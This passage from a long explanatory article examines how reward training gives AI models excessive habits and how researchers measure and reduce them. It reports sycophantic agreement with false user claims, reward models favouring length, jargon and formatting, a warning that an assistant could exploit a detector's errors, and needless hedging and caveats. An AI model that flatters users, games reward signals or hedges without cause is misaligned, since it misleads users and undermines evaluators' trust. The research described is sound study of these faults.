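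The error bars reflect variation between sampled answers, not between repeated training runs, so some of the gains could be specific to these models. Many of the evaluations are internal to OpenAI. Jagadeesh and colleagues also found that the trained model was harder to corrupt with harmful fine-tuning, but they say more work is needed to separate the effect of the traits from that of reinforcement learning in general.

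A beneficial trait can also spread too far. In one of the paper's examples, a user who gets itchy, watery eyes every spring asks for a definite answer, not a list of possibilities. The comparison model replies that it is hay fever. The model trained on beneficial traits replies that hay fever fits best, then adds, "I can't diagnose you for certain online". The researchers present this answer as better calibrated, and it may be, but the user might see it as just another caveat.

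### When is transfer broad, and when is it narrow?

A habit should spread most easily when the same change to the model produces it everywhere. Unlike a correct answer, the word "goblin" is the same whatever the question. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) tested this idea on a toy task where a small network could earn reward with a shortcut that worked for every prompt. The shortcut was coherent across prompts, while correct answers had almost no coherence (0.03). If the same holds for large assistants, a stock opening or a heading will spread more easily than the knowledge that made an answer good.

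This explanation fits honesty less well, because honest health advice and honest code have few words in common. Jagadeesh and colleagues suspect that training strengthens broad tendencies that shape behaviour in many tasks. If so, models that do well on one evaluation of good behaviour should tend to do well on others. Across OpenAI's models, the average correlation between evaluations was only 0.107, which is more than chance but low enough that much behaviour could still be specific to one task. Training can also affect traits it doesn't target. For example, models trained to sound warmer made more factual errors.

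In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), researchers tried to confine a trait to one setting by training models to give risky advice under system prompts that described a special "quarantine" environment. Prompts that only resembled the originals, such as one telling the model that it was "in quarantine mode", made the misbehaviour more common again, although they had made no difference before this training.

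This suggests that a trait spreads most to settings that resemble the one where it was trained. OpenAI's employees noticed GPT-5.5 mentioning goblins in Codex, which would fit, since the company describes Codex as "quite nerdy". But OpenAI hasn't published how often the mentions occur in different kinds of request, so they may have spread just as much to serious conversations as to playful ones.

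## How can an excess be told apart from a useful habit?

A habit is excessive if it appears even when the request doesn't call for it. An assistant can put headings in every long study guide without overusing them, but it is overusing them if it also adds them when someone asks only for the year of an event. To tell the difference, a researcher needs to test some requests that call for the habit and some that don't, and count how often it appears in each group.

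### A paired test for headings

A simple design uses pairs of requests on the same subject, so that the subject can't explain a difference in style:

| Calls for headings | Doesn't call for headings |
|---|---|
| "Write a study guide to the Berlin Wall, from its construction to reunification." | "What year did the Berlin Wall fall?" |
| "Write a leaflet on paracetamol covering doses, side effects and interactions." | "Is paracetamol the same as acetaminophen?" |
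| "Give me a full guide to baking sourdough, including the starter." | "Can I freeze sourdough?" |

People have to decide which requests call for headings, even though a program can count them. A researcher could show ten readers the same answer to each request with and without headings, and keep the request only if at least eight prefer the version the test scores as correct. This limits the test to clear cases. "Why did the Berlin Wall fall?" would probably be excluded, because some readers want a paragraph and others an outline.

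Suppose three assistants answer 100 such pairs, with these invented results:

| Assistant | Headings overall | When the request calls for them | When it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 95% | 5% |
| B | 50% | 55% | 45% |
| C | 30% | 32% | 28% |

A and B use headings at the same overall rate, but A nearly always follows what readers want, while B hardly distinguishes between requests where readers want headings and requests where they don't. C is B after its developer told it to use fewer headings. C's overall rate is 20 points lower than B's, but it gives readers the form they want in only 52% of answers, compared with 55% for B.

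The overall rate also depends on what people ask. If 80% of requests called for headings, A would use them in 77% of its answers and B in 53%, so A would look like the one that overuses headings, even though it is the better assistant.

The number of requests also affects how precise the measured rate is. With 100 requests of each kind, B's rate of 45% has a margin of error of about 10 points. With ten, the margin would be about 30 points. Repeating the same ten requests wouldn't help much if those ten were unusual.

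### A paired test for agreement

Agreement is easier to test in pairs, because changing one number can change the right response. One user writes, "The Berlin Wall fell in 1989, didn't it?" and another writes the same sentence with 1991. The assistant should agree with the first and correct the second. To test how the assistant responds to pushback, a researcher can start two conversations that already contain an answer, one correct and one wrong, and reply "I don't think that's right" to both. The assistant should keep the correct answer and change the wrong one.

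Each pair also needs a neutral question, such as "What year did the Berlin Wall fall?" An assistant that answers 1991 is misinformed rather than sycophantic, so the researcher should leave that pair out.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one assistant agrees with 98% of true claims and 42% of false ones, while another agrees with 72% and 68%. If half the claims are true, both agree 70% of the time. The first is too agreeable but still responds to the facts, while the second barely responds to them. Testing with true claims also shows whether an assistant contradicts everyone. Matched cases are harder to make for praise and for judgments of conduct, because readers first have to decide whether a poem deserves praise or whether the user behaved badly.

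### How leaderboards correct for style

Public leaderboards don't sort requests in this way. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, later LMArena and now Arena, ask whatever they like, and an assistant can climb the ranking by writing in a style they prefer. *Does style matter?* (2024), from LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site, introduced a correction called style control.

The ordinary ranking applies the Bradley–Terry formula to whole models, giving each a strength β in place of an answer's score.

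For style control, LMSYS also measures how the two answers in each vote differ in length, headings, bold text and lists. The difference in length is

z = (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

LMSYS counts length in tokens, which are words or parts of words. A gap of 20 tokens gives a z of 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40. LMSYS rescales the four differences so that they are comparable, then adds them to the formula, each with its own weight γ:

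P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)))

A logistic regression estimates the models' strengths (β) and the style weights together from all the votes. LMSYS then ranks the models by β alone to estimate how they would compare if their answers had the same length and formatting.

Length had the largest weight, at 0.249, followed by lists at 0.031, headings at 0.024 and bold text at 0.019. If the rescaling is in standard deviations, as is usual, an advantage of one standard deviation in length raises an even chance of winning to 56%, and the same advantage in lists raises it to 51%. When LMSYS left length out, the weight for lists rose to 0.111, probably because answers with lists tend to be longer.

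Those weights aren't directly comparable with the 19-point advantage that Movva and colleagues found for formatting on the same site, which looks much larger. LMSYS's weights are for a typical difference in the number of lists or headings, and they also adjust for the strength of the models.

The correction changed some ranks considerably:

| Model | Rank without style control | Rank with style control |
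|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 |

LMSYS lists Llama 3.1 405B among the models that rose substantially, but it stayed sixth overall and gained only one place on hard prompts.

Leaderboards that use automated judges have the same problem. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 requests with baseline answers, which also come from GPT-4 Turbo. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed how easily a developer could exploit the judge's preference for length. The baseline model beat its own ordinary answers 64.3% of the time when told to answer in as much detail as possible, but only 22.9% of the time when told to be concise.

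Their correction predicts the judge's choice for model m against baseline b with

P(m beats b) = logistic(θ_m − θ_b + φ × tanh(d / s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) × h)

Here logistic(x) means 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), θ is a model's general strength, d is the difference in length, and s is the standard deviation of d. The tanh function levels off, so the thousandth extra word counts for less than the tenth. The last term allows for the difficulty h of each request, which affects some models more than others. After fitting the formula to the judge's past choices, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and average the predicted probability over all requests.

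With this correction, the concise version of GPT-4 Turbo had a win rate of 41.9% and the detailed version 51.6%. An older GPT-4 that wrote short answers rose 20 places in the ranking, and a Mistral model trained with DPO and best-of-16 fell eight. The ranking's correlation with Chatbot Arena's rose from 0.94 to 0.98, but with only 38 models, that gain falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

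Arena's *FAQ* confirms that the site still extends the Bradley–Terry model with style features. The *Leaderboard Changelog* records an exception from August 2025, when Arena returned its search leaderboard to the ordinary formula because style affected votes on search answers differently. In May 2026, Arena added two more terms for votes that interrupt an ongoing conversation. One corrects for a preference for the answer on the left, and the other for an advantage to models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier replies.

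### What the corrections miss

A longer answer may win because it contains something useful. LMSYS gives the example of an answer that is longer and better because it explains its reasoning step by step. The regression's estimate of the effect of length then includes part of the benefit of the explanation.

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes another leaderboard with this difficulty. On Showdown, a response 2,000 tokens longer than the competing response won 67% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. When Scale AI used a regression to control for length, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from first place to fourth. Scale AI attributes part of Gemini's earlier lead to a bias for longer responses, but the regression would give the same result if Gemini's longer answers had been more informative.

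Scale AI also controls for loading time, because people tended to choose the answer that took longer to appear. It suggests that they associate waiting with careful thought. But some slow models reason for longer, and Claude's "thinking" versions beat its ordinary ones on difficult prompts. Controlling for loading time alone moved the thinking version of Claude Opus 4.1 from second place to seventh, so the adjustment may have removed some credit the model deserved.

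A correction for length can also reward bad answers for being short. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about the same length. The altered answers had an uncorrected win rate of 3.7%, but a simple length correction raised it to 25.9% because the regression attributed the losses to shortness. Limiting the weight on length lowered the rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the uncorrected rate.

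Even a perfect correction for length wouldn't measure how much of that length is excess. Suppose two assistants know the same things, but one writes at length only when the request calls for it and the other is always brief. Voters prefer the first assistant's answers to requests that need detail, such as study guides. If the regression attributes that advantage to length, it rates the two assistants equally, and the first gets no credit for judging when to write more. To detect padding, a leaderboard would have to estimate the effect of length separately for requests that call for detail and requests that don't.

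Tone raises the same issue. Arena added emoji count and a language model's rating of each chatbot's tone to its style control. Neutral answers lost to very positive ones 64% of the time, but also to very negative ones 54% of the time. Arena thinks the negative answers probably won because some users ask for insults with prompts like "Roast me". The model that rated tone was told to ignore the user's messages, so its labels can't separate insults users asked for from those they didn't.

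### The Llama 4 episode

In April 2025 Meta promoted its new model Llama 4 Maverick by citing a high rank on LMArena, but it had entered an "experimental chat version" rather than the model it released. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the experimental version ranked second, or fifth with style control. The released version ranked 32nd when LMArena added it. The gap in quality may be smaller than those ranks suggest, since The Decoder notes that the scores were often very close.

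LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests. The version's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, and often included emoticons. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Meta denied a separate accusation of training the models on test questions.

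Style control lowered the experimental version by only three places. If length and formatting explained its whole advantage over the released version, we would expect it to fall much further. Some of the remaining advantage may have come from tone, since the experimental version also dropped when Arena controlled for emojis and sentiment. It may also have been better at conversation in ways that visitors were right to reward. The published contests include the prompts, so a researcher could check whether the long answers also won when the request was simple.

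In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found 27 private Meta models on the site in the month before the launch. Trying many versions and publishing the best score is best-of-N applied to whole models. In a hypothetical case where random error typically moves a score by 10 points, the best of 27 equally good versions would score about 20 points too high. If the versions differ in style, picking the top scorer will also favour whatever style voters like. Many of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes with Meta on the leaderboard.

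If Arena first tested a model anonymously, it now marks the model's score as "preliminary" until enough people have voted on the public release. Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (last updated in April 2026), limits the leaderboard to generally available models.

### Finding habits that nobody has named

A paired test or a style correction works only for a habit that someone has already thought of. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) looks for unknown ones in preference data. A language model reads pairs of answers and proposes principles that could explain the choices, such as "prefer the answer with more examples". An embedding model groups similar principles, and the method keeps one from each group. It then tests these on the data and discards those that explain the choices poorly.

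The result is a list, or "constitution", of at most n principles, chosen to let a language model reproduce as many of the original choices as possible. A short list is easy to read and check, but a principle can predict choices without having caused them. For example, "Prefer the longer answer" would predict choices well if people were really choosing the answers with more facts and those answers tended to be longer.

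A principle can also fit the data on average but be wrong for a whole class of requests. In the earlier worked example, "prefer headings" would agree with 62% of the votes overall and might well make the list, but it would fail if a researcher ran the method on the quick questions alone.

This kind of analysis also works only if the paired answers differ in the habit. *Feedback Forensics*, a toolkit for such analysis, found that paired answers in PRISM rarely differ in bold text, so a preference for bold would be hard to detect there with any tool. Movva and colleagues' method has the same limit.

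Developers can also search an assistant's answers for overused words. After OpenAI traced its models' mentions of goblins to a reward, it looked for related words and found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become tics too, but that most uses of "frog" were legitimate. Counting animal names would not have shown this difference, so someone had to check whether the conversations called for them.

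Automated behavioural audits try to do this checking at scale by having a language model grade long transcripts or thousands of separate answers. They should look for errors in both directions. If Anthropic had measured only sycophancy in Claude Sonnet 5, it would have missed the slight increase in "wet blanket" responses.

These audits also need to consider context, since a heading or an apology can be right in one conversation and pointless in another. Arena, which now grades AI agents' work as well as chat, had a similar problem with the fixed rules it used until October 2026 to detect failed computer commands. The rules sometimes counted a correct test or an empty search as a failure, so Arena replaced them with a language model that considers what each command was for.

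But the grader may itself be biased. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* found that automated judges preferred flattering answers more often than people did. *Style Outweighs Substance* reports that automated judges' preferences don't correlate with more concrete measures of how well models behave. A grader is probably safer when asked a narrow question, such as whether an answer contains praise, than when asked which of two answers is better.

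### Tests before release, monitoring and attentive readers

A fixed set of prompts is the best way to catch a known habit before release, because a developer can run the same paired requests on every version. But it can't reveal a habit that none of its prompts test for, which is partly why OpenAI's tests missed the sycophancy of the GPT-4o update. Lamparth and colleagues have also shown that good scores on a fixed set of answers don't prove that a correction worked.

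Monitoring real conversations can reveal habits that are too rare or too specific to appear in a test. Counting words in ChatGPT's answers revealed its frequent mentions of goblins, which had never shown up as a falling test score or an odd training curve. Such a count measures how common a word is but not whether people want it. OpenAI didn't find the first rise in these mentions especially alarming, and it traced the cause only after GPT-5.4, when users had been reading about goblins for months.

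People who read many answers closely can notice a pattern that nobody has defined. OpenAI's first count included "goblin" only because a safety researcher had noticed the word. But close reading by a few people doesn't show how common a habit is, and a vague impression is easy to overrule, as OpenAI did with its testers' unease about the GPT-4o update.

A paired test makes an impression harder to dismiss. To test the impression about goblins, a developer could ask for 100 fairy tales and 100 bug fixes and count the creatures in each.

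## Which changes to training, prompts and settings reduce the excess?

A developer who has confirmed an excess can change the training data, correct the reward, make the reward depend on the request, or adjust the finished assistant with prompts and settings. Changes to data and rewards work fairly well against jargon, vagueness and length bias. Unjustified agreement is harder to reduce because several of these fixes also remove justified agreement. Much of the evidence comes from tests of reward models, so it is less clear how much an assistant trained on the corrected rewards would improve.

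### Comparisons in which the exaggerated answer loses

Public reward models overrate jargon, probably because it often appeared in the winning answers in their training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore added comparisons in which the answer with jargon loses. They searched the original training data for pairs in which neither answer used jargon, and had GPT-4o rewrite the losing answer to fill it with jargon. They then paired this rewrite with the original winner, which was still labelled the better answer.

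For example, a labeler might have compared two plain answers about freezing sourdough and preferred the one that says to slice it first. In the added pair, that answer is preferred to a version of the other that uses terms like "cryogenic storage" and "starch retrogradation". The team mixed such pairs with ordinary comparisons from Chatbot Arena to keep the training data from becoming too artificial, then trained the reward models further on the mixture.

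Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The average gap between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on RewardBench, a standard test of whether a reward model picks the better answer, hardly changed. But the five features responded very differently:

| Exaggerated feature | Change in miscalibration (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
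| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Agreement | +3.8 |
| Lists and structure | +4.7 |

The method failed on lists and flattery because the reward models had no excess to correct. They already chose lists about as often as people did, and flattery slightly less often, so penalising either moved the models away from people's preferences. The small gain for length may be close to the best possible, since people's votes on individual pairs of answers testing length were nearly random.

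In the added pairs, the response with the exaggerated feature is always rejected. A reward model can learn from them to score jargon lower on average, but not that a specialist may want it. To show when lists are useful, a developer would need pairs in which the list is preferred for a how-to question and rejected for a question about a date. Bharadwaj and colleagues also measured overall quality only with RewardBench, which they call a coarse guide to the reward models' usefulness in practice.

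### Synthetic data against agreement

Training data meant to reduce sycophancy can include users who are right as well as users who are wrong. In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023), Wei, Huang and colleagues at Google DeepMind built such data from 17 public datasets of labelled text. They turned each label into a true or false statement, such as "'This movie is great' is positive sentiment", and added an invented user who agreed or disagreed with it. In one example, a professor of linguistics rejects that statement, and the model learns to agree with the statement anyway.

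A model can't get this data right by always agreeing or always disagreeing with the user, so its answer has to depend on whether the statement is true. This works only for statements the model can already classify correctly. Wei and colleagues therefore tested each model on 100,000 examples without the user's opinion and removed those it got wrong. Without this filter, the model might learn to guess whenever a user gives an opinion, because it couldn't distinguish the correct responses from random ones. In later tests, a 62-billion-parameter model trained with the filter was almost perfect, while one trained without it behaved erratically.

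The team tried the method on Flan-PaLM models, which Google had already trained to follow instructions. After training with it, the models matched the user's view 4.7–10.0% less often on questions about politics and philosophy and on survey questions about language research. The team also tested false sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446, that the user claimed to believe. The larger models had tended to agree with the user before the training. Afterwards they rejected nearly all the sums, even though the new data contained no maths. The smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, got worse and agreed with the false sums even when the user gave no opinion. It may have passed the filter by guessing.

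The extra training takes little compute, about 20 minutes on 64 chips for the smallest model and six hours on 512 chips for the largest. However, the data consists of agree-or-disagree questions in a fixed template, which are very different from conversations where an assistant praises a poem or takes sides in a quarrel. The filter also removes the claims that the model gets wrong, which are the cases where a user's opinion should count most. ChatGPT and Google's Bard showed little sycophancy on tests of this kind even in 2023, so good results on such tests are weak evidence of how a model behaves in longer conversations.

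### Correcting the score for length

The simplest change to the reward is to subtract points for length, such as 0.1 points per 100 words. The padded answer about the Berlin Wall is about 80 words longer than the plain one, so it loses 0.08 more points, and with k at 5 its odds fall by a third. A study guide that needs 600 extra words loses 0.6 points, which cuts its odds by 95% unless the extra content raises the reward enough to offset the penalty. The same rate can therefore be too low for quick questions and too high for study guides.

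*ODIN* (2024) describes a reward model that learns to correct for length from the data. Its two outputs together predict the labelers' choices. Training makes one output track length and leaves the other almost uncorrelated with it. The developer then discards the length output and trains the assistant on the other. Longer answers are sometimes better because they contain more, so discarding the length output may also discard some of the credit for that content.

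Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, adjust a reward model's scores without changing the model itself. They estimate the typical score for answers of each length and subtract it, so the adjusted score measures how an answer compares with others of similar length.

Correcting reward scores for length can go wrong when the correction pools different kinds of request. Suppose a reward model ignores length, but study guides are long and score about 3, while answers to quick questions are short and score about 1. Across the dataset, longer answers then tend to score higher. A correction fitted to all the answers subtracts points for length, so the longer of two equally good study guides gets a lower score.

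Fein and colleagues found this problem when they tested the method on five reward models. Across all prompts, the method reduced the average size of the correlation between length and score from 0.32 to 0.04. Among answers to the same prompt, it rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. Best-of-N and preference training compare answers to the same prompt, so the same-prompt correlation is more relevant to an assistant's behaviour. Fein and colleagues were promoting a rival method, but their explanation doesn't depend on which method is better.

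### Removing a direction from the reward model

That rival method changes the reward model's internal calculations. The model converts an answer into a long list of numbers, called activations, and its last layer turns them into a score. If wordier answers shift the activations in a consistent direction, a developer can remove the part of the activations along that direction before the model calculates the score.

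To find the direction for length, Fein and colleagues took concise and padded correct solutions to the same maths problems. They averaged the activations for each group, subtracted one average from the other, and scaled the result to a length of 1. If p is this direction and h is the list of activations for a new answer, the corrected activations are

h_new = h − α × (p · h) × p

The dot product p · h measures how far the activations extend along p. The number α sets the strength of the correction, and setting α to 1 completely removes the part of the activations that lies along p.

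The effect on the score is easy to work out if the last layer is a weighted sum, as it usually is. If w is the list of weights, then

new score = old score − α × (p · h) × (w · p)

The last factor, w · p, is the number of points the reward model gives for one step in the direction of length. If the model rewards padding, this factor is positive and the correction takes points from long answers. If the model penalises padding, it is negative and the correction gives points back to them. The developer doesn't have to know in advance which way the model is biased.

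In the earlier maths test, the correction reduced the effect of padding a correct solution for all five models:

| Reward model | Effect of padding on accuracy, before (points) | After (points) |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +34.2 | +0.8 |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | −11.8 | −3.0 |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | −13.9 | −3.1 |
| Allen AI Llama 8B | −25.0 | −6.4 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | −7.5 | −5.5 |

A direction found on maths problems can make the wrong correction on other requests. On the mixed prompts of RewardBench 2, it reduced the correlation between length and score from 0.61 to 0.07 for DeBERTa, but raised it from 0.37 to 0.44 for the Allen AI model. The Allen AI model penalises padding in maths, so the correction raised the scores of long answers, including chat answers whose scores may already have been too high.

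For AlpacaEval's general requests, Fein and colleagues therefore found a new direction, using the longest and shortest of 64 answers to each of 293 prompts. On 512 other prompts, correcting the reward models with this direction reduced the average size of the correlation among answers to the same prompt from 0.10 to 0.04. They then had each reward model choose the best of 64 answers before and after the correction, and compared the two choices using AlpacaEval's adjustment for length. The corrected models' choices won 51.1% of the time on average, but the corrected Allen AI model's choices won only 46.2% of the time.

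Best-of-64 accuracy on maths rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, but the whole gain came from DeBERTa. The average for the four newer models didn't improve.

The correction slightly reduces general accuracy. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%, and the Allen AI model lost 1.9 points. Fein and colleagues conclude that the method does no significant damage, but their statistical test only rules out a loss of five points or more. The top five models on that benchmark are about five points apart, so a smaller loss could still matter.

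### Hedging improves, agreement doesn't

The same method works well on hedging. Fein and colleagues found the direction by comparing answers that express doubt with the same answers stated plainly. Before the correction, adding doubt to a right answer lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6 points. Afterwards, it lowered accuracy by at most 1.8 points for any model, and for two models accuracy rose slightly.

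The corrected scores also depend more on whether the reward model can answer the question. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the Skywork Llama model originally scored the confident version of a right answer higher than the hedged version almost every time. After the correction, it did so on 65.4% of the questions it had answered correctly and 33.7% of those it had got wrong. Training on these scores would reward an assistant for expressing doubt about difficult questions. But it might also lead the assistant to hedge unnecessarily, because the model scored the hedged version higher on about a third of the questions it had answered correctly.

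The strength of the correction, α, needs tuning for each reward model. In another test, Fein and colleagues added the words "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to answers and measured the correlation between the reward model's preferred label and whether the answer was correct. For Skywork Qwen 8B, the correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.39 with α at 1, but vanished with α at 1.5. The Allen AI model did best with α at 0.5, and at 1 it did much worse than with no correction.

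For agreement, the team found a direction that separates answers matching the user's suggestion from answers that don't. Removing it slightly reduced harmful agreement, where the model sides with a wrong suggestion on a question it would otherwise get right. Removing it reduced useful agreement much more, where the model accepts a right suggestion on a question it would otherwise get wrong. The table averages the published rates over four sets of questions, weighted equally.

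| Reward model | Harmful agreement, before | After | Useful agreement, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 67.3% | 64.4% | 43.5% | 29.0% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 45.6% | 34.8% | 47.3% | 25.6% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 25.8% | 18.3% | 43.6% | 25.7% |
| Allen AI Llama 8B | 51.9% | 50.1% | 81.8% | 28.0% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 29.3% | 24.5% | 39.2% | 26.5% |

The reward models' activations help explain this failure. Fein and colleagues trained simple classifiers on them to tell agreement with a right suggestion from agreement with a wrong one. These classifiers scored between 0.49 and 0.77, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Classifiers that separated long answers from short ones scored between 0.84 and 1. The reward models seem to represent justified and unjustified agreement in much the same way, so removing one direction from the activations affects both.

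### The smallest penalty that stops agreement from rising

Shapira and colleagues avoid this problem in theory by penalising agreement only when the user's belief is false. They look for the smallest penalty that stops preference optimisation from making the assistant more sycophantic than its base policy.

For a prompt that states a false belief, let p again be the share of the base policy's answers with the behaviour, here agreement, and let m₁ and m₀ be the averages of exp(k × score) for agreeing answers and corrections. After ideal training, the share of answers that agree is

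p × m₁ / (p × m₁ + (1 − p) × m₀)

Now subtract a penalty λ from the score of every agreeing answer. This multiplies m₁ by exp(−kλ) and leaves m₀ unchanged. The share stays at p if the two averages become equal, which means

exp(−kλ) × m₁ = m₀

Taking logarithms gives the smallest sufficient penalty:

λ = (1/k) × ln(m₁ / m₀)

If m₁ is smaller than m₀, training already makes agreement rarer and no penalty is needed.

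Suppose half of the agreeing answers score 1 and half score 0, while every correction scores 0.5. Agreeing answers and corrections then have the same average score, but the highest-scoring answers all agree with the user. If the base policy agrees half the time, training with the optimisation pressure k at 5 raises agreement to 86%, and preventing this rise requires a penalty on agreement of 0.36 points. With k at 1, agreement would rise only to 53%, and the penalty needed would be 0.12 points. A developer who increases the optimisation pressure may therefore have to increase the penalty as well.

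The penalty lowers every agreeing answer's score by the same amount, so it makes agreeing answers less likely relative to corrections without changing the relative likelihood of answers within either group. Shapira and colleagues prove that, among all ways of keeping agreement at or below its original level, this one leaves the assistant closest, in KL divergence, to the one that ordinary training would produce.

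The penalty only stops agreement from increasing. If a model endorses false beliefs in 40% of its answers before preference training, it still does so in 40% afterwards. Several models were already sycophantic before this training. A developer would also need to know which beliefs are false and which answers endorse them. Shapira and colleagues warn that endorsement is often implicit, and that an assistant trained against an imperfect detector may exploit the detector's errors.

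Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would also be impractical. Shapira and colleagues suggest using a single value for all prompts that contain false beliefs, which would stop average agreement from rising but could still let it increase on some prompts. They haven't trained a model this way, but they point to *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (Papadatos and Freedman, 2024), in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward made best-of-N answers less sycophantic. It remains untested whether the smallest penalty preserves more of the benefits of training than a cruder one.

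### Making the reward depend on the request

A single correction for length or lists can make answers shorter or lists rarer on average, but it can't fix pooling. For example, a penalty on all headings makes them rarer in how-to answers as well as quick ones. Separate scores, as in the earlier worked example, remove headings only from the quick answers.

A request doesn't always contain enough information to score an answer correctly. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) describes a reward model that receives a description of the context along with the request and the answer. It was trained on comparisons in which changing the context reverses the preferred answer. For example, the one-line Berlin answer should score higher when the context is "for a crossword", and the longer one when it is "for an essay plan". Someone or something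 still has to supply the right context. If the assistant guesses it wrongly, it can give the wrong kind of answer with no sign of a problem in the score.

Writing a checklist for each request also makes the reward more specific. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) takes the criteria from the user's instruction, so "in one paragraph" becomes an item on the checklist. But a checklist of things to include can still reward padding. Suppose the checklist for the Berlin question gives three points for the year, one for the exact date and one for mentioning reunification. An answer giving only the year would earn three points out of five, while the padded answer would earn all five.

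The developer can repair this checklist by deleting the criteria for the date and reunification, which the person didn't ask for, or by adding a criterion worth three points for answering in a sentence or two. With that criterion, the plain answer earns six points out of eight and the padded one earns five. Scale AI hasn't yet tried adding such a criterion to its medical rubrics.

Either repair requires judging what the person needs. A language model that writes checklists may itself favour thoroughness, so the developer should test it on pairs of simple and detailed requests before using it in training. Even a reward with the right criteria doesn't prevent sharpening.

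### System prompts and user settings

Developers can change a system prompt within hours and without any training, which is why OpenAI used one to limit the damage from its GPT-4o update. But an instruction such as "avoid headings", like a blanket penalty, can discourage headings even where they are useful. Explaining in the prompt when headings are useful leaves the model more room for judgement. An instruction can also have too strong an effect, as the instruction to be factual did with Gemini 3.8 Flash.

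After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI said it would refine its training and system prompts to steer models away from sycophancy. It also planned to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction when collecting feedback, and to let more people test models before release. It published these plans without measurements of how well they worked.

OpenAI also argued that one default can't suit the 500 million people then using ChatGPT each week. Users could already write custom instructions, and the company promised a choice of personalities and a way to give feedback during a conversation. It later gave developers a verbosity setting for its GPT-5 models, with low, medium and high levels.

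These settings help most when a person's tastes are stable, such as always preferring paragraphs to bullet points. They help less when the same person wants different things from different conversations, which was common in PRISM. Someone who chooses short answers because they usually ask quick questions may get a study guide that is too thin. Training a model for one personality can also change its answers to users who didn't choose that personality, as happened when mentions of goblins spread from OpenAI's Nerdy personality.

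An instruction can lose its effect as a conversation continues. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, gave models a system prompt and checked whether they still followed it later. GPT-3.5 and a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 had drifted noticeably within eight rounds. The researchers linked this to the models paying less attention to the original prompt as more text accumulated. Newer assistants may follow instructions for longer, but a developer can easily test this by asking for no lists in the first message and counting the lists in each later answer. Repeating the instruction during the conversation is a simple remedy, though it gives the model more text to process.

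### Steering the assistant's activations

Researchers can also change an assistant's activations as it writes, much as Fein and colleagues change a reward model's. *Persona Vectors* (2025) finds a direction for a trait such as sycophancy by having a model answer the same questions under instructions to show the trait and under instructions to avoid it. This direction, the persona vector, is the difference between the average activations for the two sets of answers. To make an answer less sycophantic, the developer subtracts a multiple of the vector from the activations as the model writes.

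This reduced sycophancy in small open models, but strong steering also lowered their scores on a test of general knowledge. The researchers then tried adding the vector during further training instead. If the training data contains flattery, the added vector already shifts the model toward flattery, so training changes its parameters less. When the developer stops adding the vector, the model is less sycophantic than it would have been after ordinary training. This method preserved more of the model's general ability than strong steering did.

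A persona vector for sycophancy could have the same problem as the agreement direction in reward models. If an assistant represents warranted and unwarranted agreement similarly, subtracting the vector will reduce both. A developer could check for this with the paired test for agreement.

### The remedies compared

The gains in this table come from different tests, so their sizes aren't directly comparable.

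| Remedy | Trait | Measured gain | Known limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added pairs in which the exaggerated answer loses | Five features, mainly jargon and vagueness | Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5% | Miscalibration rose for lists and agreement |
| Synthetic data with users' opinions | Agreement | Models matched users' views 4.7–10.0% less often | The smallest model began to accept false sums |
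| Separate outputs for length and quality | Length | The quality score was almost uncorrelated with length | It may discard credit for useful detail |
| Calibration after training | Length | Correlation across all prompts fell from 0.32 to 0.04 | Correlation within a prompt rose from 0.10 to 0.12 |
| Removing a direction | Length | Correlation within a prompt fell from 0.10 to 0.04 | A direction found on maths may not suit chat |
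| Removing a direction | Hedging | The average penalty fell from 22.6 points to about zero | Reward models sometimes preferred needless hedges |
| Removing a direction | Agreement | Harmful agreement fell by 2 to 11 points | Useful agreement fell by 13 to 54 points |
| Smallest penalty on agreement | Agreement | A proof, but no training result | It needs a reliable detector and leaves existing sycophancy in place |
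| System prompt to be factual | Agreement | Gemini 3.8 Flash became much less sycophantic | It also withheld appropriate support |
| Persona vectors | Sycophancy | Small open models became less sycophantic | Strong steering reduced general knowledge scores |

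## Does removing one excess create another, or cost something users valued?

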